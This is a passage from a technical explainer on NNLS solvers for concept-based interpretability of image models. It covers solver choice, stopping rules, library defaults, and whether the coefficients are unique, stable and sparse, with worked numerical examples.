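where I is the identity matrix and ρ is a positive number that the user chooses. It affects the speed but not the solution. With ρ = 1 and everything starting at zero, all three vectors in the running example are within 0.001 of their final values after 25 rounds. The second entry of d settles at −0.5, which is the inner product of w₂ with the residual. The coefficients to report are those in u, because v can contain small negative numbers.

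Fel and colleagues chose ADMM because it produces the dual variables, which scikit-learn doesn't return. They wrote their own version in JAX, a library for computing on graphics processors (GPUs), and solved the first equation of each round by conjugate gradients, which needs only matrix–vector products. Starting from scikit-learn's solution made the dual variables converge considerably faster. With a fixed bank, though, the dual variables are −Wᵀ(a − Wu), so anyone can compute them directly from another solver's solution if it is accurate.

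An older method, multiplicative updates, multiplies each coefficient by the matching entry of Wᵀa divided by the matching entry of WᵀWu. It is simple but tends to be slow, and it cannot turn a positive coefficient into an exact zero unless the matching entry of Wᵀa is zero. Near the solution of the running example, each update multiplies the tree trunk coefficient by about 0.89, so the coefficient keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Counting the positive coefficients would then give an active set of two concepts instead of one.

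### When to stop

Stopping when the coefficients barely change is risky. After two steps of projected gradient from zero, the running example is at (0.49, 0.55), and the third step changes the coefficients by only about 0.05 and 0.03. With a loose stopping rule, the method would stop there and return slightly more tree trunk than saw blade. Checking the optimality conditions would catch the error, because w₁ still has an inner product of 0.37 with the residual. For ADMM, the usual test is that the gap between the two copies and the change in u between rounds are both small.

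Blondel and Dupre la Tour's code measures how badly the optimality conditions fail. The violation is the absolute value of w_jᵀe if the coefficient is above zero, and w_jᵀe or zero, whichever is larger, if the coefficient is at zero. The code adds up the violations over all concepts and all activations in the batch. By default, scikit-learn stops when the total is at most one ten-thousandth of its value in the first pass.

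Because the total covers the whole batch, an image's computed coefficients can depend slightly on the other images, even though its exact solution doesn't. In a batch of 100,000 similar activations, the permitted total equals the combined first-pass violation of ten of them, so a few difficult activations could still be far from their solutions when the rest have converged. Checking the conditions for each activation separately will find them, and Lawson–Hanson can then solve them again.

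### One image or millions of patches

Lawson–Hanson is the best choice for one image and a bank of a few dozen concepts. It has no step size to set, its zeros are exact, and the problem is too small for speed to matter. This is also true for the 49 locations of a 7-by-7 grid.

The iterative methods suit large batches because most of the work can be shared. All of them can run using only WᵀW and Wᵀa, and WᵀW depends only on the bank, so it can be computed once and reused for every activation. With 25 concepts it has 625 entries. For ResNet-50's activations of 2,048 numbers, computing Wᵀa takes 51,200 multiplications per activation, and each round of projected gradient or coordinate descent then takes about 625. Even 200 rounds at all 49 locations of an image take about 9 million multiplications, including those for Wᵀa, far fewer than the 4 billion or so that ResNet-50 needs to process the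 image.

Stacking the activations as the rows of a matrix A turns the projected gradient update into

U ← max(0, U − η(UWᵀW − AW)),

which consists mainly of products of large matrices. GPUs are very good at these. *Exact Sparse ℓ0 Nonnegative Least Squares* contrasts this with a version of the problem that sets a strict limit on the number of concepts per input, for which its authors found nothing better than solving the inputs one by one. Coordinate descent also works on batches, but it has to update the concepts in sequence. Projected gradient updates them all together but usually needs more rounds.

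Memory can matter more than arithmetic. A million images with 49 locations each give 49 million activations, which take up about 400 gigabytes in single precision. Keeping only Wᵀa and ‖a‖² for each one takes about 5 gigabytes. These are enough to find the coefficients and also the squared error, since

‖a − Wu‖² = ‖a‖² − 2uᵀWᵀa + uᵀWᵀWu.

For the running example, the formula gives 6 − 9 + 4.5 = 1.5. When the fit is nearly perfect, the formula subtracts almost equal numbers and loses precision, so it is better to compute small residuals directly.

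Working with WᵀW also magnifies rounding errors when some concept vectors are nearly parallel, which can matter in single precision. Precomputing it saves arithmetic only when r is below 2p, because each round takes r² multiplications with the precomputed matrix and 2pr when multiplying by W and then by Wᵀ. With 2,048-entry activations, that means fewer than 4,096 concepts. A bank of 10,000 would need 100 million multiplications per round with WᵀW and about 41 million without it.

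Lawson–Hanson is still feasible for large jobs if the bank is small. If one call took a tenth of a millisecond, 49 million calls would take about 80 minutes on one processor core. The algorithm is also useful for checking a faster solver on a random sample of, say, a thousand patches.

### What the software solves

Several Python libraries can turn activations into concept coefficients, but they don't all solve plain NNLS.

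| Function | Problem solved by default | Default stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy `nnls` | Plain NNLS, one activation per call | Optimality conditions, with a limit of 3r iterations |
| scikit-learn `NMF.transform` | Plain NNLS for a batch | Tolerance of 0.0001 over the batch, with a limit of 200 passes |
| Xplique `Craft.transform` | Non-negative coefficients for a batch | None given in the manual |
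| Overcomplete `NMF.encode` | Non-negative coefficients for a batch, by HALS | Tolerance of 0.0001, with a limit of 300 iterations |
| Overcomplete `SemiNMF.encode` | Coefficients that may be negative | Tolerance of 0.0001, with a limit of 300 iterations |

SciPy, a library for scientific computing, has the simplest function, `nnls`. Given W and a, it returns u and the length of the residual. It puts no penalty on the coefficients. The length it returns is not squared, which is easy to overlook. In the running example it is 1.22, which is 50% of the length of the activation. The unexplained share used earlier is the square of this ratio, 25%.

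The algorithm inside `nnls` has changed between SciPy versions. Version 1.14 used a faster variant of Lawson–Hanson by Bro and de Jong, and its documentation includes a tolerance, `atol`, that loosens the solution when raised. By version 1.16, SciPy had returned to the classical algorithm, and `atol` no longer had any effect. The developers scheduled its removal for version 1.18, and SciPy has since released 1.18.1. Depending on the version, setting `atol` in an old script may therefore loosen the answer, have no effect, or make the script fail.

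In scikit-learn's *NMF*, the `transform` method holds the learned bank fixed and solves for the coefficients of new activations, using coordinate descent by default. The letters are swapped, so W is the coefficient matrix and H is the bank, with one concept per row. Unlike `nnls`, the class requires non-negative data.

The setting to check is `alpha_W`, which penalises the coefficients. It is zero by default, and `transform` then solves plain NNLS. If the user raises it and leaves the other settings alone, the penalty is

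½ · alpha_W · p · ‖u‖²,

where p is the number of entries in the activation. This shrinks the coefficients, but it can bring in more concepts instead of removing them. In the running example, setting `alpha_W` to 0.1 changes the solution from (1.5, 0) to (1.22, 0.06), so the tree trunk enters the explanation. Setting it to 1 gives (0.39, 0.35), which makes the two concepts look almost equally present. A penalty that favours few concepts requires changing a second setting, `l1_ratio`.

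Because of the factor p, even a small `alpha_W` can have a large effect. With 2,048 entries and a single concept vector of length 1, a value of 0.001 reduces the coefficient to about a third of its unpenalised size. The fitted object keeps this setting, so a penalty chosen while learning the bank also applies to every new image. Someone who learns a bank with a penalty and then uses SciPy for new images will get unpenalised coefficients, which are not directly comparable with the stored ones.

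`sklearn.decomposition.non_negative_factorization` accepts a bank from another source directly as `H`, but the user must set `update_H=False`. With the default settings, current versions ignore the supplied bank, issue a warning, and learn a new one from the images to be explained.

In Xplique, the library of Fel and colleagues, the `transform` function takes either images or precomputed activations. The manual doesn't name the solver or mention any tolerance or penalty for this step. Computing Wᵀ(a − Wu) for a few results is the quickest way to check whether they are plain NNLS solutions.

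Overcomplete is a library from the Kempner Institute, a research centre at Harvard. Its manual page *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization (NMF)* lists four solvers, including HALS, projected gradient and multiplicative updates, and recommends HALS because it usually gives the best reconstruction. With multiplicative updates, users should expect tiny positive coefficients where the exact solution has zeros.

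Overcomplete's Semi-NMF needs more care because Kempner Institute's *Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization (Semi-NMF)* reverses the usual definition, requiring non-negative concept vectors but allowing negative coefficients. With the bank from the running example, the best fit under those rules is (3, −1). Kempner Institute documents Convex NMF as the library's only variant for data with negative entries that keeps the coefficients non-negative.

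## Checking whether the solution is unique and stable

A set of coefficients that meets the optimality conditions is a solution, but it may not be the only one, so two correct solvers could return different coefficients. If one solution had 1.5 units of saw blade and another that fit equally well had none, neither number would describe the image.

This can happen only to the coefficients. The reconstruction Wu is the same in every solution.

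### Why the reconstruction is unique

The reconstruction is the point of the concept cone nearest to the activation. The cone of a finite bank is closed, meaning that it contains its own edges, so a nearest point exists. It is also convex, so the midpoint of any two of its points is in the cone too. Suppose two different points of the cone, y and z, were both at the smallest distance from a. Their midpoint m would satisfy

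‖a − m‖² = ½‖a − y‖² + ½‖a − z‖² − ¼‖y − z‖².

The last term makes m nearer to a than y and z are, which contradicts the assumption. There is therefore only one nearest point.

The residual e, the squared error, the inner products w_jᵀe and the head's output for the reconstruction, h(Wu), are therefore also the same in every solution. If two solvers return values of any of these that differ by more than rounding error, at least one hasn't converged.

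### Independent concept vectors

The coefficients are unique for every activation if the concept vectors are linearly independent, meaning that a linear combination of them is zero only when all its weights are zero. If u and u′ are two solutions, they have the same reconstruction. Then W(u − u′) = 0, so u = u′ by independence.

A bank of 25 concepts in 512 dimensions, the size of the activation before the final layer of ResNet-18, has plenty of room to be independent. One would expect it to be, but NMF doesn't guarantee it. The factorization can return the same vector twice or a column of zeros, and some dependent banks are harder to spot. For example, no vector in this bank is a multiple of another:

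(1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1).

But the first two add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the last two. An image with that activation has at least two explanations with no concept in common.

If W has rank 25, which `numpy.linalg.matrix_rank` can check, the coefficients are unique for every image explained with this bank, and no other uniqueness checks are needed.

### Banks with more vectors than dimensions

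At most p vectors can be linearly independent in p dimensions, so an overcomplete bank always fails the rank check. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) note in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that banks joined from all classes are typically overcomplete. Most sparse autoencoder decoders are also overcomplete.

The smallest interesting case has three vectors in two dimensions:

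w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), w₃ = (1, 1), with the activation a = (2, 1).

Since w₁ + w₂ = w₃, one unit of each of the first two can be exchanged for one unit of the third. The coefficients

(2 − t, 1 − t, t)

therefore fit the activation exactly for every t from 0 to 1. Suppose the vectors stand for "grass", "dog" and "dog on grass". At t = 0 the explanation is two units of grass and one of dog. At t = 1 it is one unit of grass, one of dog on grass, and no dog.

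The solver determines which of these solutions the user sees. Lawson–Hanson starts with w₃, which has the largest inner product with the activation, and ends at (1, 0, 1). Coordinate descent from zero takes the vectors in the order given and stops after one pass at (2, 1, 0). If w₃ came first in the bank, coordinate descent would converge to (1, 0, 1) instead, so reordering the vectors can also change the explanation.

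Neither answer looks suspicious, because each uses only two concepts. Some solution always has no more active concepts than dimensions. If the active vectors are linearly dependent, we can adjust their coefficients without changing the reconstruction until one reaches zero, and repeating this leaves an independent set. *A Fast Coordinate Descent Method for High-Dimensional Non-Negative Least Squares* (2024) proves a general version of this result and shows that such a solution is unique once we fix which coefficients are zero. This is a weak kind of uniqueness, since both (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have it.

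When the solution isn't unique, one can still report a range for each concept. The ends of the range are the minimum and maximum of u_j over all non-negative coefficients that give the same reconstruction. Finding each end is a linear program, which many libraries can solve. In the example, grass ranges from 1 to 2, while dog and dog on grass each range from 0 to 1. Every best explanation therefore contains at least one unit of grass, but either of the other two concepts can be absent.

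Another option is to pick the solution with the smallest total coefficient. Here the total is 3 − t, so the choice is (1, 0, 1). Zhao (2012) showed in *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* that this rule leaves only one candidate exactly when the active vectors are linearly independent and some vector q has an inner product of 1 with every active concept vector and less than 1 with every other. In the example, q = (1, 0) works.

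The rule depends on the lengths of the concept vectors, though. If w₃ were (0.4, 0.4), (2, 1, 0) would have the smallest total. If it were (0.5, 0.5), all the solutions would have the same total, so the rule wouldn't determine which one to use. Foucart and Koslicki (2014), in *Sparse Recovery by means of Nonnegative Least Squares*, show that this tie always occurs when the entries of each vector add up to 1. It is therefore better to scale the vectors to length 1 than to a sum of 1 before applying the rule.

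### Activations outside the concept cone

The activation (2, 1) is inside the concept cone, so the fit is exact. For activations outside the cone, the residual isn't zero, which usually makes the coefficients unique even when the bank is overcomplete.

By the optimality conditions, every active concept vector is perpendicular to the residual. If the residual is non-zero, the vectors perpendicular to it form a space of p − 1 dimensions. Suppose that the bank is in general position, meaning that any p of its vectors are independent (or all of them, if it has fewer than p). Then at most p − 1 concept vectors can lie in that space, because p independent vectors need p dimensions. These concept vectors are independent, so only one set of coefficients is possible. *Sparse recovery by thresholded non-negative least squares* (Slawski and Hein, 2011) gives a short proof of the same result using the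 faces of the cone.

With the three-vector bank, the activation (2, −1) is outside the cone. Its reconstruction is (2, 0), and the only solution is (2, 0, 0).

Real activations are often outside the cone. A non-negative bank can reproduce every non-negative activation only if, for each of the p entries, it has a concept vector that is nonzero only in that entry. Few learned banks would come close to meeting this condition.

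General position is the weaker part of the argument. Vectors drawn at random from a continuous distribution are in general position with probability 1, but NMF produces vectors with exact zeros, and shared zeros confine them to a smaller space. Adding a third entry of zero to each vector in the example shows the effect:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0), with the activation a = (2, 1, 1).

The activation is now outside the cone, with a residual of (0, 0, 1), but all coefficients of the form (2 − t, 1 − t, t) are still solutions. The three vectors span only two dimensions, and the residual points in the third.

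Shared zeros like these can arise when a ReLU unit outputs zero for every training crop of a class, because NMF then sets that entry to zero in all the concept vectors it uses. More generally, if the vectors in a group are non-zero only within the same m entries, any m + 1 of them are linearly dependent.

Verifying general position for a whole bank is impractical because it means finding the spark, the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, which is NP-hard in general according to *Safe Feature Elimination for Non-Negativity Constrained Convex Optimization* (2019). Checking each solution is much easier.

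### A test for one solution

The following test takes little work once the solver has finished:

1. Compute the residual e and its inner product with every concept vector.
2. Collect all the concepts whose inner product is zero, including those with a coefficient of zero.
3. Compute the rank of the collected vectors. If they are independent, the solution is unique.

The test works because every solution has the same residual. A concept whose inner product with that residual is negative must have a coefficient of zero in every solution, so every solution uses only the collected concepts. If those are linearly independent, only one set of coefficients gives the reconstruction.

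| Bank | Activation | Solution | Collected concepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | (1.5, 0) | First | Unique |
| (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) | (1.5, 2, 0) | (1, 0.5) | Both, independent | Unique |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | First | Unique |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | All three, dependent | Undecided |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | All three, dependent | Undecided |

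Checking that the active concepts are linearly independent doesn't show that the solution is unique, because the active vectors in Lawson–Hanson are always independent. The algorithm adds a concept to the active set only if it has a positive inner product with the residual. The residual is perpendicular to all the vectors already in the set, so the new vector can't be a linear combination of them. The solution (2, 1, 0) would pass this check even though there are infinitely many other solutions.

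The second step, like the optimality check, needs a tolerance. A loose tolerance is safer here because collecting too many concepts can make the test inconclusive but can't make it pass wrongly.

The last two rows of the table have the same test result, but the activation (2, 1) has many solutions and (1, 0) has only one. Foucart and Koslicki give the exact condition for uniqueness when the fit is perfect, and it applies here with the reconstruction in place of the activation. The solution u is unique exactly when no non-zero vector v satisfies Wv = 0 with v_j ≥ 0 for every unused concept. If such a v existed, the coefficients could move slightly along it without changing the reconstruction or becoming negative.

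When the active vectors are independent, one linear program can check whether u is unique. It maximises the total amount of the concepts that u leaves out, over all non-negative coefficients that give the same reconstruction. If the maximum is zero, u is unique. For (2, 1, 0) the maximum is 1, reached by using one unit of dog on grass. For (1, 0, 0) it is zero, because replacing grass with dog on grass would require a negative amount of dog.

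*Safe Feature Elimination for Non-Negativity Constrained Convex Optimization* also certifies uniqueness. Its method identifies coefficients that must be zero in every solution, and the solution is unique if the remaining concept vectors are linearly independent. With 3,000 concepts in 2,048 dimensions, the method must eliminate at least 952 concepts before the rest can be independent.

### Banks whose concepts can cancel

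All this assumes that the non-negativity constraint restricts the mixtures, which isn't true for every bank. In *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (Slawski and Hein, 2012), the minimum requirement is that some vector q has a positive inner product with every concept vector. This half-space condition means that all the concept vectors lie strictly on one side of a flat surface through the origin.

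A non-negative bank without zero columns always meets the condition, because the inner product of q = (1, 1, …, 1) with each concept vector is the sum of that vector's entries, which is positive. In the running example, the sums are 2 and 3. Every bank from ordinary NMF is non-negative, so it meets the condition once any zero columns are removed.

A signed bank may fail. For example, the vectors

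(1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1)

add up to zero, so no q can have a positive inner product with all three. Whenever the condition fails, some mixture of the concepts, with no negative amounts, cancels to nothing. Any amount of that mixture can join a solution without changing the reconstruction. The activation (2, 1) has the solutions (2, 1, 0), (3, 2, 1), (102, 101, 100) and so on without limit. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*, use this argument to prove that the condition is necessary for even one activation to have unique coefficients.

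The fit becomes meaningless too if the bank is in general position and has more vectors than dimensions. The cancelling mixture must then include at least p + 1 concepts, since any p of them are independent. Those concepts can reproduce any activation if negative coefficients are allowed, and adding enough of the cancelling mixture makes all the coefficients positive without changing the result. Every activation, even one from random noise, therefore has a perfect non-negative fit, so a residual of zero is not evidence that the concepts suit the image.

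Centring a bank on its own mean always breaks the condition, because the centred vectors add up to zero. If the average vector that Bhalla and colleagues subtract is taken over the same words as their bank, plain NNLS would have no unique solution for any image. Rescaling the centred vectors to length 1 doesn't fix this, because they still add up to zero when each is weighted by its old length. Their method also penalises the coefficients, which stops them from growing without limit.

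Adding the negative of each concept vector as an extra column lets NNLS handle Gabor filters, but it also violates the condition. Slawski and Hein point out that any ordinary least-squares problem can be written this way, so the non-negativity constraint no longer restricts the fit. The coefficients of a filter and its negative can both rise by the same amount without changing the fit, so only their difference can be meaningful. That difference is unique if the original filters are linearly independent.

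For other signed banks, such as those from Semi-NMF or a sparse autoencoder, a linear program can search for a vector q with w_jᵀq ≥ 1 for every concept. If it finds one, the bank meets the condition. Slawski and Hein also measure the width of the margin, which affects how well NNLS resists fitting noise.

Random vectors give a rough idea of when to expect failure. According to a formula that Wang and colleagues quote, a bank of r vectors with independent zero-mean Gaussian entries meets the condition with probability

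2^(1−r) × [C(r−1, 0) + C(r−1, 1) + … + C(r−1, p−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 20 vectors in 10 dimensions the probability is exactly one half, and with 40 vectors it is about 0.05%. Learned directions aren't random, but a bank with many more signed vectors than dimensions should be checked.

### When a sparse solution is the only one

Some overcomplete banks guarantee unique coefficients even for activations inside the cone, provided that the explanation uses few concepts. The theorems assume that the activation is exactly Wu and that u is k-sparse, meaning at most k of its coefficients are above zero. They give conditions under which no other non-negative coefficients produce the same activation.

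*Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications* (Donoho and Tanner, 2008) gives a geometric condition for uniqueness. The coefficients are unique exactly when the active concept vectors are linearly independent and span a face of the cone, which is a flat part of its boundary, such as an edge or a side. The active vectors span a face if some vector q is perpendicular to all of them and has a positive inner product with every other concept vector. Any second solution must give the same reconstruction, which is perpendicular to q, so it can't include any other concept. For an activation outside the cone, −e partly meets this condition, because its inner product with every concept vector is zero or positive.

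In the example with grass, dog and dog on grass, the cone's edges run along w₁ and w₂, and w₃ is inside the cone. The activation (1, 1) can be explained as one unit of dog on grass or as one unit each of grass and dog, so even an explanation that uses only one concept may not be unique.

Computing the spark doesn't reveal this problem. By a theorem in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), every activation has at most one k-sparse solution if and only if the spark is greater than 2k. Any two of the three vectors are independent, so the spark is 3, and no activation has two different one-concept explanations. But the theorem doesn't rule out a second explanation that uses more concepts. NNLS doesn't favor sparse solutions, so it could return the two-concept explanation of (1, 1) rather than the one-concept explanation.

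Wang and colleagues prove that an overcomplete bank needs at least 2k + 1 dimensions for every k-sparse solution to be unique. In p dimensions, any p + 1 concept vectors are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. The weights must include both signs, because otherwise the half-space condition would fail. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different non-negative mixtures with the same result, which together use at most p + 1 concepts. If p were 2k or less, one of these mixtures would use at most k concepts, and it would not be unique.

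Even one-concept explanations therefore need at least three dimensions, which is why the two-dimensional example fails. With 512 dimensions, the limit is k = 255. Donoho and Tanner construct a bank that reaches this limit. Its rows are a constant and the lowest-frequency sines and cosines, so one would not expect NMF to learn it.

**A guarantee from overlap.** Elad, Zibulevsky and Bruckstein (2008), in *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique*, link uniqueness to how much the concept vectors overlap. First choose a q that meets the half-space condition and divide each w_j by w_jᵀq. Call the results z_j, and let c be the largest value of |z_iᵀz_j| / ‖z_i‖² for any two different concepts. A k-sparse solution is unique if

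k < ½(1 + 1/c).

To prove this, let v be another solution minus the sparse one, both in rescaled coefficients, and let S be the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Because Σv_j z_j = 0 and every z_j has an inner product of 1 with q, the entries of v sum to zero, so the negative entries account for half of S. Taking the inner product of Σv_j z_j = 0 with z_i shows that no entry can exceed cS/(1 + c) in absolute value. An entry of v can be negative only where the sparse solution has a positive coefficient, so at most k entries are negative. Hence S/2 ≤ kcS/(1 + c). If k is below the threshold, this holds only when S = 0, so the two solutions are identical.

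The guarantee is usually too weak for concept banks. It covers two-concept explanations only if c is below 1/3 and five-concept explanations only if c is below 1/9, but NMF vectors often overlap far more than that. In the running example, q = (1, 1, 1) gives c = 1, so the guarantee covers no explanations, even though the vectors are independent and every solution is unique.

*Recovering Non-negative and Combined Sparse Representations* (Natesan Ramamurthy, Thiagarajan and Spanias, 2013) gives a higher threshold by replacing c with the largest cosine between two concept vectors. This threshold can't be right as stated. For grass, dog and dog on grass, the largest cosine is 0.71, so the threshold is 1.21 and every one-concept explanation should be unique. But (1, 1) can be explained by dog on grass alone or by grass and dog together. The proof assumes that rescaling the concept vectors doesn't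 change which groups of them form a face of a related polytope, but shrinking the unit vector along (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) puts it on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), where it is no longer a corner.

Donoho and Tanner also calculated how often a k-sparse solution is unique when the bank is random. For r zero-mean random vectors in general position in p dimensions, solutions switch abruptly from almost always unique to almost never unique as k passes about 2p − r. In 512 dimensions, this threshold is about 424 active concepts for a bank of 600 vectors and 256 for a bank of 768. It reaches zero at 1,024 vectors, so when a bank has more than twice as many vectors as dimensions, almost no solution is unique, however sparse.

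Non-negative banks should do better because their vectors all lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. Donoho and Tanner made a random Gaussian bank meet this half-space condition by adding a row of ones. Across all ratios of p to r and of k to p, this raised the share of cases in which nearly every sparse solution is unique from 31% to 56%. Wang and colleagues studied random banks of zeros and ones, also with a row of ones. For any fixed ratio of dimensions to concepts in these banks, the largest number of active concepts for which a unique solution is guaranteed grows in proportion to the size of the bank.

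These results explain why a large non-negative bank can have unique coefficients. However, learned concept vectors are not random and include near-duplicates, and a real activation nearly always has a residual. The test on the residual is therefore more informative for a particular image.

### How far the coefficients can move

Even when the coefficients are unique, a tiny change in the activation can change them a lot. An explanation isn't much use if such a change switches it from "saw blade" to "tree trunk". When the concept vectors are linearly independent, there is a simple limit on how much the coefficients can change for a given change in the activation.

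Let a and a′ be two activations, with reconstructions y and y′ and coefficients u and u′. The residual a − y makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction from y to any other point of the cone, so (a − y)ᵀ(y′ − y) ≤ 0. The same is true with the roles exchanged. Adding the two inequalities gives

‖y − y′‖² ≤ (a − a′)ᵀ(y − y′) ≤ ‖a − a′‖ ‖y − y′‖,

so the reconstruction never moves further than the activation does. This part is true for any bank.

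The smallest singular value of W, written s, is the shortest length that Wv can have when v has length 1. The difference between the reconstructions, W(u − u′), is therefore at least s‖u − u′‖ long. Combining the two steps gives

‖u − u′‖ ≤ ‖a − a′‖ / s.

In the running example s is 0.382, so the coefficients can move at most 2.6 times as far as the activation. The activation (1.5, 2, 0) has length 2.5 and coefficients (1, 0.5). Moving it by 0.1, or 4% of its length, to (1.585, 1.947, 0) comes close to this limit. The coefficients change to about (1.22, 0.36), so the tree trunk's coefficient falls by more than a quarter.

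The cause is the small angle between w₁ and w₂. For two concept vectors of length 1, the factor is 1/√(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. The factor is 1 for perpendicular vectors, about 3.2 when the cosine is 0.9, and 10 when the cosine is 0.99. The vectors in the running example have a cosine of 0.95, so rescaling them to length 1 gives a factor of 4.4. This factor applies to the contributions u_j‖w_j‖, not to the raw coefficients.

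When two concept vectors are nearly identical, raising one coefficient and lowering the other by a similar amount barely changes the fit, so their sum is much better determined than either coefficient. For example, if the set contains two such vectors for grass, the split between them may be unreliable even though the total amount of grass is not. It is then better to report the total, or to merge the vectors before explaining any images.

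The bound can also overestimate how much the coefficients change. At the activation (2, 1, 1), only the saw blade is active, and small changes to the activation move its coefficient by at most 1/‖w₁‖ = 0.71 times their length. As long as the active set stays the same, the worst-case change depends only on the smallest singular value of the active vectors. Slawski and Hein's 2012 error bound for noisy data contains the same quantity.

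We can easily calculate how much the activation can change before the active set changes. For each unused concept, the margin is the size of its negative inner product with the residual, divided by the length of the part of its vector that is perpendicular to the active ones. The tree trunk's margin is 0.5/0.71 = 0.71, so no smaller change in the activation can bring it into the explanation. An unused concept with a margin near zero is worth mentioning, since the explanation of a slightly different photograph could include it. The active concepts need a similar check, because a small coefficient can easily drop to zero. For the saw blade's coefficient to do so, the activation would have to change by at least 2.12.

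For an overcomplete bank, some non-zero v gives Wv = 0, so no bound covers the whole bank. The local calculation still works if the solution is unique, its active vectors are independent, and every unused concept has a positive margin. If the coefficients aren't unique, even a negligible change can make a solver switch to a different explanation.

These calculations leave out the encoder, which may turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the activation. To test the encoder and NNLS together, one can shift the image by a few pixels or resave it as a JPEG, then recompute the coefficients. The calculations also treat W as fixed, although another run of NMF might produce a different bank.

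## Controlling how many concepts are used

An explanation that lists all 25 concepts in a bank is hard to read, even when its coefficients are unique and stable. NNLS often leaves concepts out, but it has no setting to control how many it uses.

### Where the zeros come from

A concept stays out when using more of it would not reduce the error, which means that its inner product with the residual is zero or negative. Writing out the residual shows how this happens:

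w_jᵀe = w_jᵀa − (u₁w_jᵀw₁ + … + u_r w_jᵀw_r).

If the bank and the activation are non-negative, w_jᵀa is never negative. A concept that shares a non-zero entry with the activation can get a weight of zero only if the active concepts overlap with it enough to cancel this term. In the running example, w₂ᵀa is 4 for the tree trunk. The saw blade has a weight of 1.5 and an overlap of 3 with the tree trunk, so it contributes 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. Subtracting this from 4 leaves −0.5, so the tree trunk gets a weight of zero.

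Which coefficients are zero depends on how the concept vectors overlap. If the vectors in a non-negative bank were all perpendicular, every concept that shared a non-zero entry with the activation would get a positive coefficient.

Nadisic, Cohen and colleagues (2020) note in *Matrix-wise ℓ0-constrained Sparse Nonnegative Least Squares* that the non-negativity constraint tends to produce sparse solutions but doesn't guarantee them. For example, if an activation is the sum of 25 independent concept vectors, the only solution has a coefficient of 1 on every concept, and small changes to the activation leave all 25 coefficients positive. All the coefficients can be positive even when the fit is poor. Adding a vector perpendicular to all 25 concept vectors to the activation increases the residual without changing any coefficient, and a 2,048-dimensional space has 2,023 dimensions of such vectors.

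Pooling can also add concepts, as it did for the two patches that used one concept each but whose mean used both.

The only general limit on the number of concepts is that some solution uses at most rank(W) of them. *A Fast Coordinate Descent Method for High-Dimensional Non-Negative Least Squares* extends this to coefficients that also have upper bounds, where some solution has at most rank(W) coefficients strictly between their bounds. For 25 independent vectors the rank is 25, so the limit allows all 25 concepts. For the joined ImageNet bank of 25,000 vectors in 2,048 dimensions, it still allows up to 2,048.

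### Overlap as a built-in penalty

With a large bank, one might expect NNLS to use many concepts just to fit noise. Slawski and Hein show that some banks resist this without any added penalty, and call such banks self-regularizing. The property depends on the margin τ₀, which measures how far all the concept vectors lie to one side of a plane through the origin. (In their notation, p counts the concept vectors and n the activation entries, which are r and p here.) For concept vectors of length 1,

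τ₀ = the largest τ for which some q with ‖q‖ ≤ 1 has w_jᵀq ≥ τ for every j.

The half-space condition from the previous section is the same as τ₀ > 0. A self-regularizing bank needs more than that, since its margin must stay above some fixed positive constant however large the bank is. The margin is also the distance from the origin to the nearest weighted average of the concept vectors:

τ₀² = the minimum of ‖Wλ‖² over λ ≥ 0 with λ₁ + … + λ_r = 1.

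Slawski and Hein recommend solving this small problem before using NNLS, and it takes about as much computation as NNLS itself.

The margin acts like a penalty on large coefficients. Let S be the sum of the coefficients. Since w_jᵀq is at least τ₀ for every concept, qᵀWu is at least τ₀S. The squared error is (qᵀe)² plus the squared error in the directions perpendicular to q. If the activation is pure noise with mean zero, qᵀa is small compared with the length of the activation, so (qᵀe)² is roughly (qᵀWu)², which is at least τ₀²S². Fitting the noise with large coefficients therefore adds an error that grows with the square of their sum.

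For 25 perpendicular vectors of length 1, the weighted average nearest the origin gives each vector a weight of 1/25, so τ₀ = √(1/25) = 0.2. For the running pair rescaled to length 1, it is the midpoint of the two vectors, and τ₀ = 0.987. If the coefficients sum to 10, the reconstruction can be as short as 2 with the perpendicular vectors but no shorter than 9.87 with the running pair. Most of this difference comes from how much the vectors overlap rather than how many there are. τ₀ is 0.71 for two perpendicular vectors and 0.98 for 25 vectors with a cosine of 0.95 between every pair.

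If the activation were noise equally likely to point in any direction, NNLS would use both concepts in a perpendicular pair 25% of the time, but both in the running pair only 5% of the time. With 25 perpendicular concepts, it would use 12.5 on average, and in 2,048 dimensions these would explain only about 0.6% of the activation's squared length. The explanation would then list about a dozen concepts that aren't in the image, with little improvement in fit.

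Overlap between the concept vectors reduces overfitting but also makes their coefficients harder to tell apart. The table shows both effects for 25 unit vectors with the same cosine between every pair. The last column gives the largest possible change in the coefficients per unit change in the activation.

| Cosine between concepts | Margin τ₀ | Largest movement of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
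| 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 10 |

A moderate overlap between concept vectors gives a reasonable balance. Slawski and Hein prove that random banks with non-negative entries can have a good margin and still keep sparse mixtures distinguishable, but banks learned by NMF have no such guarantee. In a random bank with entries uniform between 0 and 1, the typical cosine between two concept vectors is about 0.75.

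A good margin doesn't guarantee that a solution will use few concepts either. In one set of simulations with random non-negative banks in 500 dimensions, Slawski and Hein found solutions with up to about 330 active concepts, two-thirds of the number of dimensions.

### Whether activations satisfy the noise assumptions

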